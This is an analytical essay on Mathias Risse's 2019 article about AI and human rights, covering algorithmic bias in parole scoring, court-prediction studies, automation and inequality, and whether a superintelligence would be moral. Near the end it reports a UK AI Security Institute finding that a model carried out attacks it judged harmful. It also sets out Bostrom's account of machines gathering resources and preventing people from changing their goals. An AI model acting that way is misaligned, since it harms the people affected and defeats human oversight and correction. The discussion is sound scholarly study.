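# Mathias Risse's "Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence: An Urgently Needed Agenda" (2019)

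## The article, its author and its three time horizons

*Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence: An Urgently Needed Agenda* (2019) is a sixteen-page article by Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard University, about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human rights and may affect them in the future. Risse discusses algorithms that help to decide on parole and insurance, an economy that may stop needing much of its population, and machines that may one day outthink humans or have a claim to rights themselves. He addresses people who work on human rights because he fears that engineers will shape the future without them.

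Risse came to AI from political philosophy. He earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2000 and taught at Yale before moving to Harvard in 2002. Much of his work is on global justice, or what people owe one another across borders in matters such as trade, taxation, immigration and climate change. His six books include *On Global Justice* (2012) and *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), according to his Harvard Kennedy School profile, *Mathias Risse*.

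In 2018 Risse also became faculty director of the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, a research center at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. According to the school's history of the center, it started a program on technology and human rights that same year. In 2025 the school renamed the center the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights in honor of a $10 million gift from the investor Vincent Ryan. Risse is still its director.

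The article came out three times. Risse (2018) is the working paper, released in May 2018 as Harvard Kennedy School RWP18-015. An open-access version appeared the same year in *Revista Publicum*, a journal of the law faculty at the State University of Rio de Janeiro. Risse (2019) is the version published in *Human Rights Quarterly* in February 2019 (volume 41, number 1, pages 1 to 16). The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) turned seventy in December 2018, and Risse's center marked the date with a conference on AI and the Declaration's next seventy years.

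### Human rights, the UDHR and the Guiding Principles

Human rights are rights that people have because they are human, whatever their nationality, sex, religion or other status. The examples in the United Nations' *What Are Human Rights?* include life and liberty, freedom from slavery and torture, freedom of opinion, and the right to work and to education. Human rights law applies mainly to governments, obliging them to do some things, such as hold fair trials, and to refrain from others.

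The basic list of these rights is the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (UDHR), which the General Assembly proclaimed in Paris on 10 December 1948. Several of its thirty articles bear directly on AI: protection against discrimination (Article 7), a fair hearing by an impartial tribunal (Article 10), privacy (Article 12), free expression (Article 19), work (Article 23) and an adequate standard of living (Article 25). The General Assembly adopted the declaration as a common standard for all nations to work towards, not as a treaty. Binding obligations came with later treaties, above all two covenants that entered into force in 1976, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights.

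Companies build much of the AI in question, and the main international standard for them is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, even where national law does not demand it. People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to a remedy, through the courts or otherwise. The central procedure is human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for the harm it causes or might cause, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. It should judge severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. The principles create no new obligations in international law, so a company can ignore them without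 necessarily breaking any law.

Risse holds that the UN Guiding Principles apply to AI, and he draws from them questions about the worst potential impacts, the most vulnerable groups and how people can obtain a remedy. He also thinks they imply that work on the values of future AI systems has to begin now. He has some support in the Principles, under which due diligence should start as early as possible in the development of a new activity. But according to the UN commentary, due diligence is meant to identify the effects on specific people in a specific setting, so it suits a parole algorithm far better than a system that doesn't exist yet.

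### What Risse means by AI, and where he starts

Risse defines intelligence as "the ability to make predictions about the future and solve complex tasks", and artificial intelligence as the same ability in a machine, such as a phone, a drone, a self-driving car or a household robot. He emphasizes machine learning, the type of AI that detects patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to predict what will happen next.

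This definition concerns performance and does not require a machine to understand, feel or want anything, so it covers both a program that scores prisoners for parole and a machine cleverer than any human. That breadth lets Risse discuss the two in one article, but it also makes them easy to conflate. One of his supporting claims is now dated. He describes algorithms as "noise-free", meaning that they reach the same decision when given the same problem twice. This is true of a fixed scoring formula but not of today's chatbots, which usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question in different ways.

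Risse writes that the central idea behind human rights is that human life is inviolable. He thinks this idea tacitly assumes that humans rank above other forms of life, which merit less protection. He defends special protection for humans but adds that it does not entitle them to do whatever they like to animals or the environment. The ranking has been easy to maintain so far because no other creature has stood in humanity's way for long. Intelligent machines might, since they could be sentient and intellectually superior to humans, and eventually perhaps morally superior too, though they would not be alive in the familiar sense.

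The UDHR contains no such ranking. It does not mention animals, and the closest it comes is Article 1, which attributes "reason and conscience" to all human beings along with equal dignity and rights. The assumption of superiority is therefore Risse's interpretation, and a reasonable one, since a list of rights for humans alone needs some ground for excluding everything else. But a defender of human rights does not need it, because one can hold that every person needs protection from governments and employers without taking any view on how people compare with dolphins or machines. Superior machines would not weaken that argument, but they would raise the separate question of whether machines need protection too. Article 1 makes that question hard to avoid, because a machine might conceivably have reason and conscience. In an interview that Harvard Kennedy School published for the UDHR's seventieth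 anniversary, Risse said that if intelligent machines come to demand a share of power and protection, "we may have to rethink at least the scope and the name" of the Declaration.

### Short, medium and long term

In the 2018 article, Risse promises a survey organised by short-, medium- and long-term perspectives but does not define them. He defined them in a follow-up working paper, *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (February 2019).

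The short term covers what is already happening, which scientists and lawyers can study. Risse describes the UDHR as reflecting the industrial age, with a state that can provide services, a public sphere where people debate opinions, a partly organized workforce and a fairly detailed legal system. New technology changes how people can exercise rights that suited such a society, and how states and other powerful bodies can interfere with those rights.

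In the medium term, technology has thoroughly transformed society, but machines do not yet have moral claims of their own. Risse expects changes in work, medicine and warfare. He suggests that prenatal selection could, over generations, make the wealthy noticeably better-looking than the poor. He admits that this period is beyond what present social science can study and that history is of limited help, since each innovation leads to others and people change along with their tools.

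The long term begins when machines are so sophisticated that people must ask whether they have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake and can be wronged. Risse's candidates include cyborgs (organisms with artificial parts), humanlike robots, digital copies of human brains, and machines that don't resemble humans at all. He thinks the question could arise well before machines become smarter than humans.

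Risse concedes that the distinction between the medium and the long term "might be more analytical than temporal". The dividing line is whether machines have moral claims, which is not tied to any date. A society could have machines with such claims while its economy was still half transformed, and it would then be in both periods at once. Risse stresses that philosophers disagree about what consciousness is and what else could have it. Nobody can therefore say with confidence what crossing the line would look like, and a society might not know it had done so. This makes the horizons more useful for sorting questions than for predicting when anything will happen.

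### The order of the article

The 2018 text has five sections, which are not ordered by time horizon. Risse begins with old philosophical puzzles that AI has made practical. One is the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill different people depending on what a bystander does. Someone now has to program self-driving cars for collisions, though students used to object that real choices are never so neat. Another puzzle is whether the mind is anything more than the brain. Risse argues that if the mind is just a complex algorithm, people may eventually have little choice but to grant certain machines the same moral status as humans.

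The second section is about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the usual account, one might arise after the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass humans in intelligence. If humans can build a machine smarter than themselves, that machine may be able to build an even smarter one, and so on, possibly very fast. Risse allows that this may never happen, or may be hundreds of years away. He asks whether such a machine would be moral, drawing on Hume, Kant, Hobbes and the contemporary philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

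Risse then turns to value alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. The worry is that an intelligent system may not have good values. The stock example is a superintelligence that aims to fill the universe with paperclips, and could do so brilliantly with no regard for anyone in its way. Risse dates the AI community's recognition of the problem to 1942 at the latest, when Isaac Asimov published a story containing three laws for robots. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey humans unless that would break the first law; and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. People in the field have long found these laws too vague. A more recent attempt is the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference held in California by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks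 of powerful technology. Under Principle 10, the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should reliably "align with human values throughout their operation". Risse proposes that human rights should supply those values.

Risse turns to harms already under way only in the fourth section. He claims that technology affects the exercise of every right in the UDHR. Algorithms that learn from racist or sexist data can discriminate, fake videos can show anybody doing anything, bots can flood political debates, and hackers can attack the devices that count votes. He uses the phrase "artificial stupidity" for adversaries' efforts to turn the gains from AI into their opposite. He also worries about who owns the data. Status once depended on owning land, and later on owning factories, and he expects unequal ownership of data to do similar damage. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook,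 testified to US senators in April 2018, Risse was struck by how little the senators understood about the companies they were supposed to oversee.

The last section, on inequality, ends with the article's bleakest forecast, that rising inequality in combination with AI will probably be "the bane of the next 70 years in the life of the UDHR". Risse expects this problem to come after the harms from today's algorithms but probably before any superintelligence. He does not order the sections by importance.

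### Two abstracts, and what kind of text it is

The abstract of the May 2018 working paper could mislead readers about what the article covers. It turns almost at once to the inviolability of human life and the arrival of superior machines. It gives present threats one sentence near the end and mentions neither work nor inequality, although the article ends with inequality. Risse's new abstract for *Human Rights Quarterly* starts with discriminatory algorithms as a short-term challenge, then turns to changes in work that could call into question "many people's status as participants in society". Superior machines come last, with a warning that this part is "highly speculative". The new abstract also omits the earlier premise about human superiority over other forms of life.

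The new abstract is a better guide to the article's conclusion, and perhaps to what human-rights lawyers would want to read first. Risse was still interested in the far future. His follow-up paper of the same month is about the medium and long term. In June 2019, Risse and Livingston published *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, which is mostly about machines with something like superintelligence, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about whether anyone can build them.

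Risse calls the 2018 article a survey, and it is fair to judge it as one. It contains no new data, and some of its facts come from non-scholarly sources: a human-rights news site for the figure that up to half of all jobs could be automated, a BBC report for a program that predicted court rulings, and Wikipedia for the robot Sophia's Saudi citizenship. It mostly sketches positions that other philosophers have worked out at length. Its policy proposals are few and general. Risse wants designers to build respect for human rights into AI, the human-rights movement to take up distributive justice (fairness in how a society, or the world, shares wealth, income and opportunity), and the two communities to talk to each other. He does not draft laws or design institutions. His most concrete example of such contact is Amnesty International, which was then trying out machine learning in its own investigations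 and examining how such systems might discriminate in policing, criminal justice and access to essential services.

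## Algorithms in court and people the economy no longer needs

Risse covers present harms quickly, naming a right and then a technology that threatens it. The table matches his examples to the relevant UDHR articles, which he does not cite by number.

| Right in the UDHR | Threat that Risse describes |
|---|---|
| Freedom from discrimination (Article 7) | Algorithms in health care, insurance and parole learn from racist or sexist data |
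| Fair hearing (Article 10) | Courts take advice from algorithms that nobody can examine |
| Privacy (Article 12) | Electronic records, and eventually health sensors at home, make people traceable, and companies own the data |
| Free expression (Article 19) | Fake news and fabricated videos make it harder for people to form their own opinions |
| Political participation (Article 21) | Bots join online debates, and hackers attack vote-counting devices |

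He also mentions that AI could help poor people get legal advice, which Amnesty International was working on in India. For more on the short term, his 2019 follow-up refers readers to *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018), which examines six current uses of AI. Raso and colleagues stress that AI arrives in societies where conditions already affect people's rights. A parole algorithm could therefore be biased and still be fairer than the parole board it replaces.

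### Predicting the verdicts of a human-rights court

Risse's main example from the courts is an AI system that predicted the outcomes of hundreds of cases at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. He writes that once accuracy improves, it will be tempting to use AI to make the decisions too.

The figure comes from *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* by Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016). They collected 584 of the court's English-language judgments on three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights: the ban on torture and inhuman treatment (250 cases), the right to a fair trial (80) and the right to respect for private and family life (254). They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations for each article, so random guessing would be right half the time.

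The researchers divided each judgment into its sections and took out the final ruling. Their program counted the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases, and grouped those that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 topics. A standard classifier then learned which words and topics went with a violation. They trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every case had been used for testing. The best average accuracy, 79%, came from combining the topics with the section on the circumstances of the case. That section alone gave 76%, while the section on the legal arguments gave only 62%, partly because many judgments lacked that section.

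The court itself writes the account of the circumstances as part of the judgment, and Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might word the facts to suit the outcome. They used the judgments as a rough substitute for the original applications, which they did not have access to.

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues called this classifying old judgments rather than forecasting new ones. They added that some of the text Aletras and colleagues used still contained court arguments that referred to the outcome, which inflated the results. To make real forecasts, they used summaries that the court sends to the accused government, often years before it rules. Medvedeva and McBride report in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023) that the best model had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and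 false alarms) of 0.92 on facts from final judgments but only 0.64 on the earlier summaries. They also reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found that only 12 used suitable data.

Risse's worry about automated verdicts doesn't depend on the 79% figure, but the figure made such verdicts seem closer than they were. Even a perfect forecaster would not give anyone a fair hearing, because it would predict outcomes from patterns in past cases, whereas a court has to answer the arguments in front of it and sometimes has to change the law.

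### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

American courts already use predictions about defendants, including scores from Northpointe's COMPAS program, which rate from 1 to 10 how likely a person is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did in the two years after they were scored. These are the main results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

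| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the two groups reoffended at different rates and that the scores were equally accurate for both. The third row broadly supports Northpointe, since a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

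Both sides can be right about the numbers, because the three rows depend on one another. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the program rates higher risk. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates higher risk is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

In ProPublica's data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If *v* and *t* were both 60% for each group, the program would still wrongly rate 42% of Black non-reoffenders as higher risk, but only 26% of white non-reoffenders. No adjustment can make all three rows equal as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes this kind of mistake.

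According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in ProPublica's data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also distorted the figures in the third row but barely affected the first two, on which ProPublica relied. A deeper problem is that ProPublica could only count new arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups, and an algorithm that learns from them will repeat the exaggeration. This is what Risse means when he warns that algorithms can automate the status quo.

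Risse attributes discrimination to biased data, but the arithmetic shows that accurate data could also produce unequal errors. Someone then has to choose which inequality matters. A judge who wants to know what a high score means will look at Northpointe's measure, but a defendant who won't reoffend will care more about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, as ProPublica argued in its reply to the company. Human rights belong to individuals, which seems to favour the defendant's view. But the obvious way to equalize the rates of wrong labels is to set a different threshold for each race, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment.

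### Do algorithms beat humans, and are they consistent?

Risse writes that algorithms do better than humans "wherever tested", even though they perpetuate human biases. That claim was already too strong in January 2018, when Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. In medicine, the evidence has since moved in Risse's favour. Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system got 83% of very hard simulated medical cases right, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. How well an algorithm compares with people depends on the task, so a good result in medicine is no reason to trust a risk score in court.

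His claim that algorithms are "noise-free" has held up less well. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) asked leading language models 500 questions from real court cases, repeating each question several times. A model's answers to the same question sometimes favoured different parties, even with the randomness setting at zero, so a litigant could win on one run and lose on another. A fixed formula such as COMPAS avoids this inconsistency, but it also repeats any mistake whenever it is given the same inputs.

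### What the law now requires

Unlike the UN Guiding Principles that Risse relied on, two newer European instruments are binding. One is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers the whole life of an AI system and includes provisions on legal remedies and risk management.

The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In June, the Dutch government's treaty database listed Canada, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified it, and gave no date for its entry into force in the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification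 does not count towards the three.

The other instrument is the EU's AI Act of 2024. It requires public bodies and some private companies, including those that use AI to price life and health insurance, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. This is close to what Risse wanted for insurance and parole. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these. The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Those rules apply to the companies that make the models, so their enforcement does not mean that courts or insurers have begun the assessments.

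### Why the rich might stop needing everyone else

A law against biased scoring would do little for people the economy no longer needs. Risse's argument about them starts from the economist Thomas Piketty, who holds that in peacetime capitalism rewards owners more than workers. As families pass on their wealth, life chances depend more and more on birth. The Great Depression and two world wars hid this tendency in the twentieth century. The historian Walter Scheidel adds that inequality has fallen substantially only after calamities such as wars, epidemics and social breakdown. Risse expects AI to widen the gap because people who build it or use it well can command ever higher pay.

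So far the rich have depended on everyone else. Landowners needed tenants to pay rent, and factory owners needed workers to run the machines and customers to buy the goods. Risse argues that owners of data and algorithms may need neither workers nor customers. In the 2019 follow-up, he imagines the wealthy withdrawing to gated communities where machines handle food production, transport and upkeep. The revolution Marx predicted would then be impossible, because workers could only overthrow an economy that still included them.

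Risse fears that if the economy no longer needs millions of people as workers or customers, there may be no point to their membership in the political community. The privileged might give them just enough to prevent a revolt. He mentions the Bantustans, the territories to which apartheid South Africa confined much of its Black population, but thinks company-owned enclaves that have wonderful social services and exclude everyone else are more likely.

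Data ownership is a weak part of this argument. Facebook's data is valuable because advertisers want to reach people who buy things, so the company needs a mass of customers, as a car factory does. The rich could do without other people only if they owned machines that could make nearly everything they wanted. Risse's scenario of gated communities depends on such machines, and owning data is not enough to provide them. He also makes the past look safer than it was. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tenants to make room for sheep, a grim precedent for what owners may do when they find a better use for their property.

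The claim that people excluded from the economy would also lose political power needs more support too. Retired people no longer work, yet they have plenty of influence in democracies because they vote. For Risse's scenario to come true, the rich would have to evade elected governments or control them. That could happen, and Risse worries about the power of technology companies for this reason, but it doesn't follow from automation alone.

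### Jobs in 2026

Risse puts the share of jobs "susceptible to automation" at up to 50%, including jobs in law, accountancy and medicine. This is an undated estimate of what machines could do, not a forecast of unemployment, since a machine can take over some of an accountant's tasks without replacing the accountant. Risse accepts that every earlier wave of technology created more jobs than it destroyed, but he thinks it naive to count on that again because people would need a radically different education to compete for the new jobs.

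Research from 2026 has found nothing like the redundancy Risse fears, though there are signs of trouble for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that in the United States employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with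 little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

Risse quotes Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who said after visiting the United States in 2017 that many middle-aged workers were already losing their jobs to automation. In 2026, the clearest warning signs concern people starting their careers. If firms stop training beginners, exclusion from work could spread slowly as older workers retire, without the mass layoffs that would alarm a government. But a gap in hiring is much less severe than a society having no use for most of its members, and we can't tell from existing studies what more capable machines will do.

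### Are human rights enough?

In the follow-up, Risse gives a philosophical reason why redundancy would be dangerous. He argues that people can demand social justice because they cooperate in a vast economic system and obey its rules. Someone who contributes to the common product has good reason to ask for a fair share of it. People outside the economy would have no "political or philosophical grounds to clamor for social justice". Arguments for human rights that appeal to the ties between people across the world would also weaken.

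One objection is that a starving person has a claim to food whether or not she has ever held a job. Article 25 of the UDHR reflects this view. It includes a right to security for people who lose their livelihood through unemployment, sickness, disability or old age, without making it conditional on what they contributed. Risse agrees that claims based on common humanity would survive, but replies that they would probably motivate few people once the rich no longer had any dealings with the poor.

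That reply addresses what people are likely to do rather than what they owe one another. Its prediction may well be right. Risse points out that billionaires dream of trips to the moon and that the wealthy evade taxes on a large scale while human-rights problems persist everywhere. But if the claims of common humanity remain valid, people without work still have their rights, including a claim to a decent life, even though they have lost their bargaining power. That claim would stand even if Risse is correct that a claim to an equal share of the economy depends on taking part in it.

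Risse concludes that the human-rights movement should fight for distributive justice now, while people still depend on one another. He draws on Marx, who argued in *On the Jewish Question* (1843) that the rights of man protect isolated individuals and their property but leave out the communal life that real emancipation requires. He also draws on the historian Samuel Moyn, who criticizes human-rights activists in *Not Enough* for trying to relieve extreme poverty without challenging wealth.

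Moyn's criticism fits the UDHR better than Marx's does. Marx was writing about eighteenth-century declarations, whereas the UDHR includes rights to work, social security and an adequate standard of living. But it sets no limit on how much richer the rich may become than everyone else. A government could guarantee every citizen food, housing and medical care while a few families came to own all the machines. Nobody would be destitute, but everyone else would depend on those families' goodwill. This is a strong reason to care about who owns the technology as well as minimum standards.

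Risse cites Scheidel's claim that only calamities bring large reductions in inequality. If Scheidel is right, a peaceful campaign for distributive justice will probably fail, and Risse admits that political will is hard to muster in ordinary times. He offers no tax, ownership scheme or income guarantee that might overcome this difficulty. The best argument for trying anyway is that people whose work the economy still needs can strike and bargain now for laws that would protect them later.

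## Would a superintelligence be moral, and could a machine have rights?

A superintelligence might not need anybody, so humans might be unable to bargain with it as workers can with an employer who needs them. Human safety could then depend on what the machine valued. In their 2019 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Risse and Livingston reused some of Risse's earlier discussion and asked what superintelligent machines and humans would owe each other.

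### Hume, Kant, Hobbes and Scanlon

Risse considers four possibilities for what machines would owe humans, each drawn from a different philosopher. David Hume thought that reason cannot tell anyone what to want. If so, a superintelligence could have any goal, even filling the universe with paperclips. Risse wonders how people could know that such a goal was misguided when the machine pursuing it was so much smarter than they were. But if Hume is right, being smarter doesn't make the machine a better judge of what is worth wanting, so people would have no reason to defer to it about goals.

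Immanuel Kant derived morality from reason. His Categorical Imperative forbids rational beings to treat any rational being, themselves included, merely as a tool. In another version, it forbids actions that could not work if everyone did them. If everybody stole, for example, there would be no property left to steal. Risse suggests that if Kant is right, a superintelligence might be a model of ethical behaviour. It might even behave better than humans, whose loyalties evolved in small Stone Age groups and are poorly suited to a global society.

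Thomas Hobbes argued that without a government, even peaceable people might attack first because they could not be sure that their neighbours were peaceable too. He concluded that everyone has reason to accept a common authority. Risse thinks that several superintelligences might reason similarly about one another, though he doubts that their arrangement would necessarily benefit humans. Hobbes's argument works because even a weak person can kill a strong one. Humans might pose no such threat to the machines, which could then agree among themselves on terms that harm humans. European governments did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, when they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without including any Africans in the negotiations.

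The last possibility comes from T. M. Scanlon's idea that morality involves responding appropriately to things of value. The human brain is astonishing, and a superintelligence might recognize this and treat people with respect. Risse acknowledges that animals also have remarkable abilities and that humans have seldom respected them for it, but he hopes that a superintelligence would do better.

### Would reason make a machine behave well?

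Of these possibilities, only Kant's would protect humans from any sufficiently rational machine, whatever its designers intended. Risse sketches the argument in three steps and leaves the last partly implicit.

1. Things have value only because rational beings choose them, so an agent that values anything must value its own capacity to value.
2. Humans have relevantly the same capacity, so the agent must value it in them too.
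3. An agent that abused humans would therefore contradict itself, and a superintelligence would see this and behave accordingly.

The argument's first step assumes that whatever makes a thing valuable must be valuable too. Aspirin is valuable because people get headaches, but nobody has to value headaches. A paperclip maximizer would find its ability to set goals useful, but it might give that ability up if doing so led to more paperclips. It might also think that paperclips are good whether or not anyone chooses them.

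Even if the machine values its own capacity, it might do so only because the capacity is its own, as a tennis player can want to win without wanting the same for her opponent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, responding to a modern version of Kant's argument, objected that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. A superintelligence also might not regard human reason as relevantly similar to its own. Kantians usually hold that every rational being has the same dignity, however clever or dull. But humans drew the line for that dignity just below themselves, and a superintelligence could draw it just below itself, leaving humans out.

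Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a different argument that coherence can lead to ethics. He starts from the fact that programmers cannot fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether clips 20 nanometres long do, though they could never hold paper. The machine would have to settle these questions itself by looking for goals that fit with one another and with its beliefs about the world. Petersen regards this as reasoning about final goals, which Hume thought impossible.

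An agent also has to be coherent over time. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel. She may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent therefore has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen thinks that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasons for cooperating with its future selves could extend to everyone.

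That extension is doubtful. An army can plan years ahead and coordinate thousands of soldiers without giving any weight to the enemy's goals. Hortense has to take her Tuesday self into account because that self can cancel the operation. A superintelligence that humans could not obstruct would have no comparable reason to cooperate with them.

Even a machine that accepted the moral argument might not act on it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes the ability to answer moral questions from the desire to do what is right. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers and still want only to make paperclips. It would have no motive to change that goal, since doing so would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

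Moral internalism does not guarantee that a superintelligence would act morally. Internalists think that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If there are also objective moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them and so be motivated to follow them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics favoured objective moral truths and 41% favoured internalism. But Dung points out that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine could still say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and an internalist would conclude that it had not really made a moral judgement.

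A Kantian can reply that a fully rational agent acts on the reasons it recognizes, but a superintelligence could be intellectually capable without being fully rational in this sense. If it can ignore a contradiction in its conduct, it is irrational by Kant's argument, but that doesn't protect anyone from it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often judged an attack harmful when asked, yet carried out such attacks. That model was not a superintelligence, and it may not have made the same judgement while it was attacking. Even so, the finding is a reason not to expect a system to behave well just because it gives good answers.

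James Dawes replied to Risse in "Speculative Human Rights" (*Human Rights Quarterly*, 2020). He accepts the call for an agenda and organizes it under five headings: capital, cybernetics, classification, control and consciousness. Dawes treats Risse's Kantian possibility as comforting and contrasts it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of how a machine could be dangerous without malice, simply by pursuing its goal. On Bostrom's account, almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and to prevent people from changing the goal, and humans could be an obstacle to both.

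Bostrom's account is the better one to plan for, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be hostile. It requires only that a capable machine could have a bad goal, whereas Kant's argument depends on three doubtful steps. Risse does not rely on Kant either. He says the matter is far from settled, and he wants designers to work on value alignment long before anyone can find out what a superintelligence thinks of morality.

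### If the mind is an algorithm, and if it isn't

Risse considers what humans would owe machines under two views of the mind. If the mind is just an algorithm, he claims, some machines may deserve the same moral status as humans. He compares this with the case for animals, which rests on how much they have in common with people. If there is more to the mind, such as consciousness, that might set humans apart. Even then, machines could own property, commit crimes and answer for them in court, as companies already do without being conscious.

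The two outcomes differ much more than they appear to in the dilemma. Companies have legal rights because those rights are useful to their owners, employees and trading partners. A court that dissolves a company may harm those people, but it does not wrong the company. Similarly, making a machine a legal person could settle who pays for an accident without implying that anyone should care what happens to the machine.

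Even if the mind were an algorithm, not every clever machine would qualify for rights. A program that calculates parole scores is also an algorithm, and it has no claim to them. Risse emphasizes how well machines may come to predict what people will enjoy or advise them on whether to stay with a partner, but a newborn baby can predict almost nothing and has full human rights. A machine's claim to rights would depend on whether it had whatever gives the baby its moral status, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

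Risse expects attitudes to change before philosophers agree. Children who grow up with a robot nanny may feel differently about robots from people who have only owned and thrown away laptops. In 2007 a US colonel stopped a test in which a mine-clearing robot kept crawling as it lost its legs one by one, because he found the test inhumane. His reaction shows how readily people sympathize with machines, even one that almost certainly felt nothing. Sympathy could therefore lead people to grant rights to machines that only seem hurt and to overlook machines that can actually be hurt.

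### Four kinds of ethical agent

In the 2019 follow-up, Risse adopts a classification by the philosopher James Moor, which he and Livingston also use in their article.

| Kind of agent | Defining feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions can help or harm people, intentionally or not | A robot that can injure someone |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safety or security features | A cash machine that limits daily withdrawals |
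| Explicit ethical agent | It can weigh ethical considerations in varied situations and resolve conflicts between them | A robot that can decide when to break a promise |
| Full ethical agent | It is an explicit ethical agent that also has features such as consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts about things) or free will | A typical adult human |

Risse argues that explicit agents might deserve less consideration than full ones, but that giving them none would be implausible. He defines explicit agents inconsistently. In the Carnegie Council interview *AI & Human Rights* (2019), he described one as outwardly indistinguishable from a human. No machine in 2026 meets that standard, but a chatbot that can discuss a moral dilemma sensibly comes close to meeting the definition in his paper.

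Moor's categories are also a poor guide to moral status, because they describe how an agent can act, not whether anyone can wrong it. A cash machine ranks above a newborn baby in the table because it has built-in safeguards for other people's benefit and the baby does not. A machine might also be able to suffer or to reason about ethics without being able to do both.

Risse's survey of theories of mind is more useful. Descartes thought people have non-physical souls, but Risse sees no reason a soul could inhabit a carbon body and not a silicon one. David Chalmers holds that the world consists of physical things, some of which have mental properties that physics cannot explain. If a brain can have such properties, a suitably organized machine might have them too.

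Physicalists, who think the mind is entirely physical, often favour functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. An artificial kidney made of silicon chips would still be a kidney if it kept the body's chemicals in balance. By the same reasoning, a machine with the right internal organization would have a mind. Daniel Dennett, also a physicalist, thought a machine with general human intelligence was possible in principle but too expensive to be worth building. Risse replies that a machine could fall well short of that and still deserve some consideration.

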